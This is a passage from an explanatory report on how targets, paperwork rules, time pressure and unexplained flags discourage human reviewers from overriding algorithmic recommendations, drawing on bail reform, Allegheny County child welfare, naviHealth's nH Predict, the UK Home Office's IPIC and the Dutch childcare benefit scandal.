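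Elections help to separate the two motives. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who broke the terms of their release changed little. An election date doesn't change the defendants or the purpose of bail, so self-protection seems the best explanation. The quick return to normal also makes it harder to believe that the judges were respecting the wishes of voters, who are in a sense their employer.

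The cover a recommendation gives judges has a limited effect. If the 15 points are added to the original 31%, judges still demanded money from more than half of the defendants for whom the state recommended leniency. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on the number of people in custody, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns the first bail decision, because some defendants who no longer had to post money would have posted it and gone home anyway.

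### Pressure from above and below in Allegheny County

Interviews can show what staff were worried about, which court records of judges' decisions do not. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37 hours of observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors who used Allegheny County's child protection score. Call screeners recommended whether to investigate a report, and supervisors made the final decision.

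Several staff members felt they should not disagree with the score too often. They knew of monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the "mandatory" label, which applied to scores of 18 and above. Nobody knew whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but staff sensed that in some months they had overridden the label too often. Some admitted that they occasionally ordered an investigation against their own judgement.

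One supervisor described a typical case in which the score is high because of the family's history, but the new allegation is minor and there is no sign of present danger. The call screener asks whether she really has to assign it. The supervisor talks it through with her, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

An unspoken limit like this may constrain staff more than a formal target would. A reviewer who knows she may override 10% of scores can use the full 10%, but one who has to guess the limit will probably stay well below it.

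Supervisors also faced pressure in the other direction, because the caseworkers who had to visit the families complained to them about investigations that seemed pointless. Supervisors found it hard to explain their decisions because caseworkers could not see the score. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 to spare the caseworkers. A call screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the score. A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble will therefore not always follow the algorithm. Her choice depends on whether she worries more about the analytics team or the caseworkers.

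Staff had to give written reasons for overriding a mandatory label, and could use the same form to report a score that looked wrong. Most saw little point in it. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right, and some staff stopped sending comments. Staff believed they disagreed with the score less often than before. A manager who saw only that overrides were falling could easily mistake this resignation for growing trust in the score.

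Workers could also resist a score without overriding it, by changing what they entered. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was wary of entering too many allegations if they might raise it unfairly. A score lowered this way needs no override, so the analytics team would have nothing to discuss. The county had told staff little about how the model worked in order to prevent such manipulation, but staff guessed anyway, and many of their guesses were right.

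These are the impressions of 13 people in one office several years ago. Staff could clearly resist the pressure, at least in the tool's early years, when they closed about a third of the reports with a mandatory label. The interviews show that some of the agreement with the score came from people who did not believe it, but not how much.

### Scores as arguments in Danish job centres

Cover can also help a reviewer who wants something from her managers. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a workshop with 35 to 40 Danish caseworkers, about ten of whom had worked in job centres. They were given the invented case of an unemployed 40-year-old woman with arthritis and early signs of depression. For each of four decisions about her, they voted on whether an algorithm should make the decision, advise on it or have no role.

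The first decision was whether to request medical documents. Of 23 votes, nine were for letting the algorithm decide and 14 for letting it advise. Job centres have to pay doctors for these documents, and management has to approve the expense. The caseworkers thought that an algorithm's advice would help them convince management to spend the money. They hoped to use a recommendation to get a client something that the budget would otherwise rule out, whereas the Kentucky judges could use one to answer the public.

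Caseworkers also imagined using the algorithm to persuade clients. One pictured telling a job seeker that an internship had helped most people in the same situation, and that this was a better guide than the three cases the caseworker happened to remember. That is reasonable as a claim about the odds, but it draws a conclusion about a person from a group, which individual justice is supposed to avoid. A job seeker who thinks she is different is also less able to dispute it than a manager would be.

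The software the caseworkers were talking about did not exist. Denmark did have a tool at the time that predicted the risk of long-term unemployment, but caseworkers struggled to understand its predictions or see what use they were. Relying on such arguments is also risky, because the software may advise against paying for the documents and so give the manager a new reason to refuse. Managers may come to expect a supporting score and turn down any request that lacks one.

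### Whether the goal deserves loyalty

The example of the 1,000 reports assumed that the ratio of 19 to 1 was correct and that the worker's fear was a distortion. But managers also have jobs to protect. Tschiatschek and colleagues treat reviewers as agents who may not do what the organisation wants. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, apply the same idea one level higher, where the public is the principal and the agents are the people who design, buy and deploy the software.

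The people who design and buy algorithms can hardly ever measure what the public really wants, so they choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that designers and buyers have reasons to choose a cheap or convenient proxy, because applicants and the rest of society bear most of the harm from its errors and outsiders can't easily tell how much better it could have been. They add that designers and buyers may put too much effort into avoiding errors that people would blame them for, and too little into avoiding others. For example, officials may worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about jailing people unnecessarily, because unnecessary detentions attract less notice.

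If the managers in the example are afraid of the newspapers, they may set the agency's threshold at 1% themselves. A worker who closes a report with a 3% risk then defies the organisation's goal, although she is doing what a ratio of 19 to 1 requires. Loyal staff would carry out the managers' self-protection more thoroughly than frightened staff could on their own, because they would apply the 1% threshold to every report. Cofone and Strandburg similarly argue that automation moves discretion to the people who design or buy the system. Their example is Amazon's abandoned recruitment software, which learned to favour men because the company trained it on its own past hiring decisions, which had favoured them.

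A recommendation also reflects a policy choice about where to set the cut-off, which the risk prediction does not. In Kentucky, about 90% of defendants fell below the cut-off for the lenient recommendation, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that matching the judges' existing practice would have required a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14. The legislature could have used the same risk score with a cut-off of 2 to push judges to be stricter. The judges' wish to protect themselves from blame would then have helped to put more people in jail.

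The Allegheny score illustrates the problem of convenient proxies. It predicted certain bad outcomes over the next two years, while many of the staff thought their job was to find out whether the child was safe now. In 2018, an official said that staff focused on the immediate allegation because they did not trust the score. But Kawakami and colleagues found that some staff objected to basing decisions on long-term risk at all. Others thought it could be useful to consider as well, but did not know how to weigh it against present danger. The county had a reason to look at long-term risk, since an agency that considers only present danger may overlook slow neglect. However, it is also easier to predict what will appear in the county's own records than to measure whether a child is safe now, and that alone is a reason to ask why the county chose to predict it.

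A firm's goal may be its owners' profit. In that case, a loan officer who makes an exception for a struggling customer costs the bank money but does not undermine any public goal. Cofone and Strandburg argue that private firms are also agents of the public for certain purposes, because anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give them duties towards it. They accept that the scope of these duties is controversial. But because such duties exist, an HR officer who puts the company's interest above fairness may be ignoring one of them.

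Cofone and Strandburg propose that outsiders look at an organisation's errors to tell whether its goal is self-serving. If one type of error is much more common than the other, or errors fall much more heavily on one group, the organisation would have to disclose more about its system unless it could justify the pattern. In the example of the 1,000 reports, a threshold of 5% leads to 180 needless investigations and 11 missed harms, while a threshold of 1% leads to 471 needless investigations and 2 missed harms. Even at the 5% threshold, needless investigations outnumber missed harms by about 16 to 1, so an imbalance doesn't prove that anyone is protecting themselves. But it would give a regulator grounds to ask the agency what ratio it uses and why.

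Overrides by staff can alert an organisation to a poor proxy. One supervisor in Allegheny County complained that teenagers reported only for missing school got high scores, though in her view this did not put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. If staff regularly close such reports and say why, managers have a reason to check how the model treats truancy. But if staff order investigations to avoid questions at the monthly meeting, the county's records will show that they agreed with the score.

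## Targets that reward agreement with the algorithm

Staff in Allegheny County had to guess how often they could disagree with a score before somebody complained. In 2023, managers at naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing care for insurers, gave case managers an explicit target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. This is the clearest documented example of an agreement target, although the company disputes accounts of how it used the target and a lawsuit about the algorithm is still in progress.

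NaviHealth worked for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they generally gain when a member leaves a nursing home sooner. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of them, bought naviHealth in 2020. It renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

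### From the prediction to the decision

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in a series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, used a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of 6 million patients. It estimated how much therapy the patient would need, how long they would stay and on what date they could leave.

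A case manager, often a therapist by training, entered the patient's details and ran the algorithm. One case manager got an estimate of 17 days for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. As the predicted date approached, the case manager gathered the medical records and decided whether to ask for more time or recommend stopping payment. One of the company's doctors, known as a medical director or physician reviewer, then made the final decision. If the insurer stopped paying, the patient could appeal, pay privately or leave.

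The doctor had the authority to decide, but the case manager usually knew more about the patient. In 2021, case managers complained that doctors were rejecting extensions for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor conceded that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents.

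The estimate was also less of a medical judgement than it looked, because it described how long similar patients had stayed, not how long they needed to stay. Some may have left because their money ran out or a daughter could look after them at home. Others may have stayed too long, since nursing homes had made money for decades by keeping patients. NaviHealth published no study of how well the predictions worked in practice.

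### What is known about the 1% target

Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that include the target. In 2022, case managers had to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 the limit fell to less than 1%. The limit applied to the combined stays of all a case manager's patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them. A staff presentation with monthly results showed that a group of case managers met the target early in 2023 but exceeded the limit in the summer.

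The claim that people faced discipline for missing the target comes from former employees. They said they risked losing their jobs even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days, and that the doctors refused most of the extensions they asked for. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, so her case doesn't show that missing the target alone could get someone fired. Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful but objected that managers had turned an estimate into a deadline after UnitedHealth bought the company.

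The company rejected the claim that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It described the prediction as a guide for families and nursing homes, and said medical directors refused coverage based only on Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. Supervisors would look into why an employee missed it, the spokesperson said, but would not apply it to an individual patient.

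Much of what the company said could be true even if the former employees are right. A medical director can make every final decision while the target influences which cases reach the director with a recommendation for more time. A case manager who expects to be asked to explain her numbers may not request an extension, leaving no record of disagreement.

### Three patients with the same prediction

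Suppose the algorithm predicts 17 days for each of three patients, and they turn out to need 10, 17 and 24 days.

| Patient | Predicted days | Days needed | Result of a 17-day stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 10 | 7 days too long |
| B | 17 | 17 | Correct |
| C | 17 | 24 | 7 days too short |

The prediction is exactly right on average. If $p_i$ is the predicted stay of patient $i$ and $y_i$ is the stay that the patient needs, the average error is

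$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(p_i-y_i)=\frac{7+0-7}{3}=0$$

But a reviewer who has to match the prediction in each case is wrong about two of the three patients. Patient A spends an unnecessary week in a nursing home, and patient C goes home a week before he can manage the stairs. The average error, ignoring direction, is (7 + 0 + 7) ÷ 3, or about 4.7 days. Nothing looks wrong in the accounts, because the insurer pays for 51 days in total and the patients need 51 days in total.

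A better algorithm might tell some of these patients apart, but on the first day it would have no data on the pneumonia that one of them will catch on the ninth. A reviewer who checks on them during the second week can find out about it, but the target penalises her for using what she learns, even though such information is the reason to have a reviewer.

A target of this kind can still improve decisions if the reviewers are bad enough. Suppose a reviewer gives every patient a week more than they need, to be safe, so that they stay 17, 24 and 31 days. Her average error is 7 days, and she would do better to follow the algorithm. An insurer that has paid for many unnecessary weeks might reasonably suspect its reviewers of this. But the target also constrains the reviewer who would have got all three stays right.

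Enforcing the prediction also makes it look more accurate. If all three patients leave on day 17, the records will contain three predictions of 17 days and three stays of 17 days, so anyone who compares them will find no errors. If the company adds these stays to its database, the algorithm will learn that patients like C stay for 17 days.

### A target for the whole caseload

The problem looks much smaller if the target applies to the average of a caseload, as naviHealth's did on paper. The reviewer can then give the three patients 10, 17 and 24 days. The total is 51 days, within the limit of 51 plus 1%, and every patient gets the right stay.

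This worked because the three patients' needs happened to add up to the predicted total. In general they won't, even if the algorithm is right on average. Suppose that each new patient is equally likely to need 10, 17 or 24 days, independently of the others, and that a perfect reviewer gives every patient exactly what they need. The chance that she misses the 1% target depends on how many patients it covers:

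| Patients covered by the target | Chance that a perfect reviewer misses it |
|---|---|
| 27 | 45% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | about 0.15% |

The first row is the size of one naviHealth case manager's caseload, though hers rose to 40 in one week. Whether she met the target would be close to a coin toss. The spokesperson said the figure came from company-wide data, and a 1% margin makes sense for a company with many thousands of patients, but it makes little sense as a monthly measure of one person. These percentages depend on the invented spread of needs, but a margin of a sixth of a day per patient will be too narrow for a small caseload under any realistic spread.

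A reviewer who can't risk missing the target will want a reserve. The target, as reported, limits only how far the total may exceed the prediction, so she can build a reserve by sending patients home slightly early whenever she has an excuse. If many reviewers do this, the average stay falls below what patients need, even though the prediction was right on average.

The target also makes patients compete with each other. If patient A stays longer because his daughter needs another week to install a ramp, his extra days use up the allowance that patient C needed. C then gets a shorter stay because of who else is on the list, even though his condition hasn't changed. A performance measure creates this scarcity, whereas the course really had only 100 places.

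The 2023 target included "short stays", in which patients soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. If naviHealth counted these at their actual length, a patient who fell seriously ill and left on day 3 of a predicted 17 would improve the case manager's figures, offsetting up to 14 days that other patients stayed beyond their predictions.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients and families joined later. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His family then paid for his care for nearly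 a year, until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of its doctors, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, though those who did won about 90% of the time. According to the newsletter, this win rate is the source of the "90% error rate" often quoted for the algorithm. It doesn't measure the algorithm's errors, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal tests the insurer's refusal rather than the prediction.

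In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. The insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining dispute is therefore about who decided, and the plaintiffs could in principle win even if the algorithm's predictions were good. They argue in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that customers paid too much for their insurance because they did not get the human review it promised. On that theory, the company also harmed members whose stays it never cut short.

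On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about the performance reviews, pay and discipline of its care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017 (*Order*, 2026). The company had called the claim that nH Predict decides coverage a "faulty premise". The judge left that argument for later in the case, so no court has yet ruled on it.

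In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group continues to deny the main allegations. At that point the court had not certified a class, so it had not allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all affected members. On 1 September, the magistrate judge had given the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

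### Denial rates before the new Medicare rule

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents that the subcommittee obtained from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused requests for post-hospital care about three times as often as requests in general, and Humana more than 16 times as often.

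These figures can't measure the effect of the 1% target. They concern requests for admission, whereas the target applied to patients already in a nursing home. The target's narrowest version also came only in 2023. Two of STAT's sources said naviHealth had also used the algorithm to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023, but the company would not confirm this.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose while it was automating parts of its reviews, but the report by the staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations does not establish that automation caused the rise. In one test, a model led to faster reviews and more refusals. The minutes of an internal meeting attributed the additional refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that was right, some of those refusals corrected earlier mistakes. The staff found the figures troubling whether software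 or people were responsible, because they suggested that insurers had replaced judgements about medical need with financial calculations.

A test at CVS supports that reading. The company tried a model designed to approve as many requests as possible and found that it threatened profits, because it approved too many requests that CVS thought it should refuse. A target that rewarded reviewers for agreeing with that model would have helped patients get care.

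### The Medicare rule on individual circumstances

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical need on the specific patient's circumstances, and may not rely on an algorithm that leaves them out. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, set this requirement in an April 2023 regulation. Insurers may use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and medical evidence must support those criteria.

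CMS told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use a tool like nH Predict to predict the length of a stay, but can't end payment on the basis of the prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first. A federal judge applied the same principle in 1987, before the software existed, ruling that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment and that insurers could not apply unauthorised blanket rules.

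In the three-patient example, the rule would forbid the insurer from stopping C's payments on day 17 simply because the algorithm gave that day. It would do less about a case manager who is behind on her target, examines C and describes a borderline case as a recovery, because a clinician would then have reassessed the patient and recorded individual reasons. The rule, as CMS described it, governs the grounds for a decision, but an agreement target affects how willing a reviewer is to find those grounds.

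CMS planned to begin audits in January 2024. It can fine an insurer or stop it from enrolling new members, but the fines are usually small for a company of this size, and CMS rarely stops enrolment. In November 2023, shortly before the rule took effect, naviHealth told the staff who reviewed admission requests to drop strict internal restrictions and use more discretion. The company said an internal review, not government scrutiny, had prompted the change.

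*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), provides some indirect evidence about compliance. It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, five months after the rule took effect. NaviHealth handled half of all requests to the 19 insurers in the review and refused 14%. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

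Patients appealed against only 18% of refusals overall. If that share also holds for naviHealth, 1,000 requests led to 140 refusals, about 25 appeals and 24 reversals. If all the other refusals were right, naviHealth was wrong in 24 of 140 cases, or about 17%, which is still a lot of mistakes about people who have just left hospital. If the patients who didn't appeal had equally good cases, the figure is 97%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, and a reversal may sometimes reflect new documents rather than a careless first decision.

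Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled care, against 11% of everyone else's. Residents may more often have conditions that skilled care won't improve, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone applied a blanket rule. But one of the restrictions that naviHealth dropped in 2023 had concerned these residents. HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out why the rates differed, and CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

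### Paying the reviewer's employer for savings

CMS has since started a programme of its own that gives the financial incentive to the company instead of the individual reviewer. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, announced in June 2025, brings more prior authorisation into traditional Medicare. CMS designed it to run for six years from January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, but does not cover nursing home stays.

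Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI and receive a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. Software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's requirements. CMS adjusts the companies' payments based on the quality of their reviews, which it can audit. Doctors may resubmit a rejected request as often as they like, and the model excludes emergency care.

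The company earns money when a refusal stands and loses it when the clinician approves the treatment after all, even though nothing in this design requires the clinician to agree with the software. In an invented example, a treatment costs $10,000 and the company keeps 15% of what it saves, or $1,500 per refusal. A careful second review of each refusal costs $100 and reverses one in ten. Each review therefore costs the company an average of $250, made up of the $100 fee and $150 in lost payments. The company would pay for these reviews voluntarily only if a wrong refusal cost it more than $2,500 on average in penalties and reduced quality payments.

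As former employees described it, naviHealth's target put the risk of disagreeing with the algorithm on the individual case manager. Under WISeR, the company bears that risk and decides how much of it to pass on to its clinicians, for example by judging them on how many refusals they reverse or by giving them little time for each case. A fall in spending would not show whether the company had passed the risk on, since wrong refusals save as much money as right ones. To find out, CMS would have to check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody resubmitted or appealed.

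## Rules and working conditions that discourage independent judgement

An organisation can discourage overrides without setting an agreement target. It can require paperwork when a reviewer disagrees, allow too little time to find grounds for disagreeing, keep relevant facts from reviewers, or hold them responsible for results they could not control. Managers usually have a respectable reason for such arrangements, most often consistency, speed or protection against prejudice, and under some conditions it is a good one.

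### Reasons for overrides but not for agreement

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants its officials should consider next, and for what action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training material after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's 2024 analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*, the material mentions recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which allowed EU citizens living in Britain to keep their right to stay after Brexit. The software uses records of people's detention, health and vulnerabilities, and data from the GPS ankle tags some of them must wear.

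Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Suppose IPIC recommends deporting a man who has a strong medical reason to stay. An official who wrongly accepts the recommendation has less time to change her decision than if she had rejected it, even though only accepting it could lead to his deportation.

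The rule pushes decisions towards whatever the software recommends, which need not be the harsher option. If IPIC recommended removing someone's ankle tag, the rule would favour that person. The Home Office won't say exactly which actions IPIC recommends, because it thinks migrants would use the information to manipulate the system. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the rule makes decisions harsher or more lenient overall.

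Even a conscientious official may respond to the extra work. Let $p$ be her estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong, $b$ the number of minutes she would spend to avoid a wrong decision, and $c$ the number of minutes an explanation takes. An override prevents a wrong decision with probability $p$ and causes one with probability $1-p$, so she will think it worth the effort when

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,b > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2b}$$

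If explaining an override takes no time, the reviewer overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. If it takes 15 minutes and she would spend 25 minutes to avoid a wrong decision, she overrides only when she thinks the recommendation is more than 80% likely to be wrong, so she accepts recommendations she thinks are 75% likely to be wrong. With a long backlog, she might be willing to spend only 15 minutes to avoid a wrong decision, and then she never overrides. Her threshold rises because only overrides need an explanation. If accepting a recommendation needed an equally long one, the threshold would return to 50%.

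A confidence threshold above 50% for overriding a recommendation can be right if officials are overconfident. Suppose that when they feel 70% sure a recommendation is wrong, they are right only 40% of the time. Overrides at that level of confidence add more errors than they remove, so a rule that deters them improves decisions. An organisation cannot assume that its officials are overconfident, but it can find out by checking a sample of overrides.

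The usual defence of the rule is that written reasons protect people from prejudiced officials, but biased software may be the greater danger. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) distinguishes "retail bias", which affects the cases one person decides, from "wholesale bias", which affects everyone the same system processes. If one official in a hundred is prejudiced against some nationality, having to explain her overrides may expose her, but all hundred can carry out the bias of a biased system without explaining anything. Privacy International recalls that in 2020, under threat of litigation, the Home Office agreed to withdraw an algorithm for sorting visa applications that discriminated between certain nationalities.

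Requiring reasons only for overrides is also a poor way to catch a prejudiced reviewer. Some of the Virginia judges were more likely to accept a lenient recommendation if the defendant was white. If such a judge overrode a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant, the file might give the reason "has missed court before". If he accepted one for a white defendant, the file would contain no reason. An auditor could not tell from the two files whether the judge had noticed the same fact about the white defendant and disregarded it.

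Privacy International's documents describe the rule but not how officials respond to it, and the share of IPIC's recommendations that officials accept is not publicly known. According to a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for people in immigration detention say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons, but the rule allows this. Evidence from other systems suggests that requiring people to explain overrides has a limited effect if the explanation can be short. Kentucky's judges, for example, only had to write something like "flight risk", and they still rejected more than half of the lenient recommendations. A few minutes of extra work could deter Home Office officials more, because they face targets and backlogs.

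The ministry justified IPIC to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), by saying that it saves staff the time they would otherwise spend looking for the next case or action to consider. That is a good reason to use software to sort a queue, but not a reason to make officials give reasons only when they disagree with the software.

In August 2025, Privacy International asked the regulator to examine IPIC and a second tool, which reviews electronic monitoring. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The complaint has no known outcome. In 2026, the regulator said that it was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration matters, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office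 over border watchlist errors*. The Home Office's *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025) announced that the ministry had finished moving its immigration casework to a new system called Atlas, so some details of the screens and deadlines may have changed.

The Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, lists IPIC in a report among the systems the ministry uses to prioritise and assess cases. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. That can be true of IPIC even if the rule works as its critics fear, because an official who accepts a recommendation in order to avoid the paperwork still makes the decision.

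### Too little time to check

In 2014, Polish employment offices began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A counsellor entered each person's answers to a set of questions, and the software calculated a profile, which the counsellor could change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that counsellors changed only 0.58% of the profiles. Counsellors had little time to question a result, they worried about how their supervisors would react, and some believed that the computer was objective. The government abolished the system in 2019.

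A low rate of changes could mean that the profiles were nearly always right. It could also mean that counsellors hardly ever checked. The share of profiles they change is

$$r = q\,e$$

where $q$ is the share they examine properly and $e$ is the share of those that they find to be wrong. Suppose the software is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 people, and counsellors have time to examine 600 cases chosen at random. They find and correct about 60 mistakes, which gives a rate of 0.6%, and leave about 940 people with the wrong profile. The same 0.6% would appear if they examined everyone and the software had made only 60 mistakes. The counsellors' own explanations make the first account more plausible, but they don't reveal how many profiles were wrong.

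The official rate may also understate how much influence counsellors had. Counsellors entered the answers, so one who thought someone belonged in a different profile could have recorded a doubtful answer in that person's favour. The counsellor would then appear in the files to have agreed with the software, as would the Allegheny County worker who was careful about which allegations to enter.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, uses the Polish system to argue that research on human oversight has concentrated on the limits of the human mind and neglected staff's working conditions. The study identifies four kinds of factor that affect how well frontline staff can oversee an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In an employment office, a policy factor might be a rule that ties each profile to a fixed list of measures, because that rule determines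 what a correction can achieve. An organisational factor would be the length of an appointment. Professionalism could include whether counsellors have the training to form their own view, and technology could include whether the screen shows them how the software reached a result.

People do accept faulty advice for psychological reasons. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which participants used software that diagnosed faults and suggested what to do about them. The software worked well for a while, then made a faulty recommendation. All the participants had become complacent to some extent, which the researchers attributed to how poorly participants gathered information before accepting a diagnosis. The participants had no clients waiting, so a heavy caseload cannot be the only reason people accept faulty advice.

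The two explanations call for different remedies. An organisation can warn its staff about complacency and train them to look for errors, but trained counsellors still need time to check. The Polish counsellors gave reasons that fit both explanations. Training might change a belief in the computer's objectivity, but it would not lengthen a short appointment or make a supervisor less disapproving.

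Introducing an algorithm can leave reviewers with less time for each person. Adensamer and colleagues point out that managers expect staff to decide faster with software while also testing its suggestions, which staff may only partly understand. Suppose a decision used to take 30 minutes and the agency now allows 20. If reading and checking the recommendation takes 8 minutes, the reviewer has 12 minutes, down from 30, to consider the person's circumstances, including any that the software does not cover.

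Staff elsewhere in Europe report similar strains. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from a research project covering Poland and seven other countries, reports that caseworkers face additional tasks and stress and that many feel they are losing their specialist knowledge, but it does not estimate how common this is. Losing that knowledge would make the problem worse over time, because reviewers who know less about the labour market need longer to spot a bad recommendation.

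Time pressure pushes reviewers towards the quickest decision, which is usually, but not always, to agree with the recommendation. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in criminal courts and newsrooms, where managers praised new software but employees avoided it as far as they could. A counsellor in a hurry might ignore a score because reading it takes longer than her usual routine of giving everyone over fifty the same leaflet. Her decisions would then differ from the recommendations without being based any more on each person's case.

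The case for speed is strong when people are waiting, because a thorough interview is of no use to someone whose savings run out before their turn. Suppose an office has ten counsellors, each with 480 minutes for appointments a day, and 200 people need an appointment each day. At 30 minutes per person, the office can see 160 people, so the queue grows by 40 a day. At 20 minutes, it can see 240, which is enough for everyone.

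Speed does little harm to independent judgement if the software takes over work that the reviewer would otherwise do. The score in the Colorado trial may have done this by summarising a family's history. An organisation gets into difficulty when it shortens appointments because it assumes the software will save time, and never measures whether it did.

### Flags without an explanation

Reviewers who have time to check a case may still not know what to check. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for staff to examine by hand. Staff were not told why the model had flagged an application. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the model treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk. In the wider scandal, the authority wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell into serious debt,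 and the government resigned in January 2021.

A flag without a reason is an invitation to search the whole file for faults. Suppose an application has 20 items that could contain a small irregularity, such as a missing signature or a late payment to the nursery, and that an honest family has a 5% chance of an irregularity in each. A reviewer who knows which item caused the flag can check that item and will find a fault in 5% of honest families' files. One who has to check all of them will find at least one fault with probability

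$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The model would therefore seem right to flag nearly two thirds of honest families. This was especially dangerous in the Netherlands because, as the authority then applied the law, a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small fault.

The lack of an explanation also hid the model's faults from the reviewers, who were best placed to notice them. A reviewer who learned that an application had scored highly partly because of the mother's nationality might have objected, or at least looked at the file differently. However, the scandal cannot show how much harm the missing explanations did by themselves, because the authority was also under political pressure to find fraud, and harsh repayment rules would have ruined some families even if every reviewer had known the reason for every flag.

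An organisation might reasonably keep a model's reasons from reviewers. A reviewer who is told that a family's income looks wrong may check the income and fail to notice that the nursery doesn't exist. Someone who reads the file without guidance gives a more independent second opinion. But the opinion is independent only if she doesn't know that the model flagged the file. The organisation could mix flagged files with randomly chosen ones, so that receiving a file would not count as evidence of fraud.

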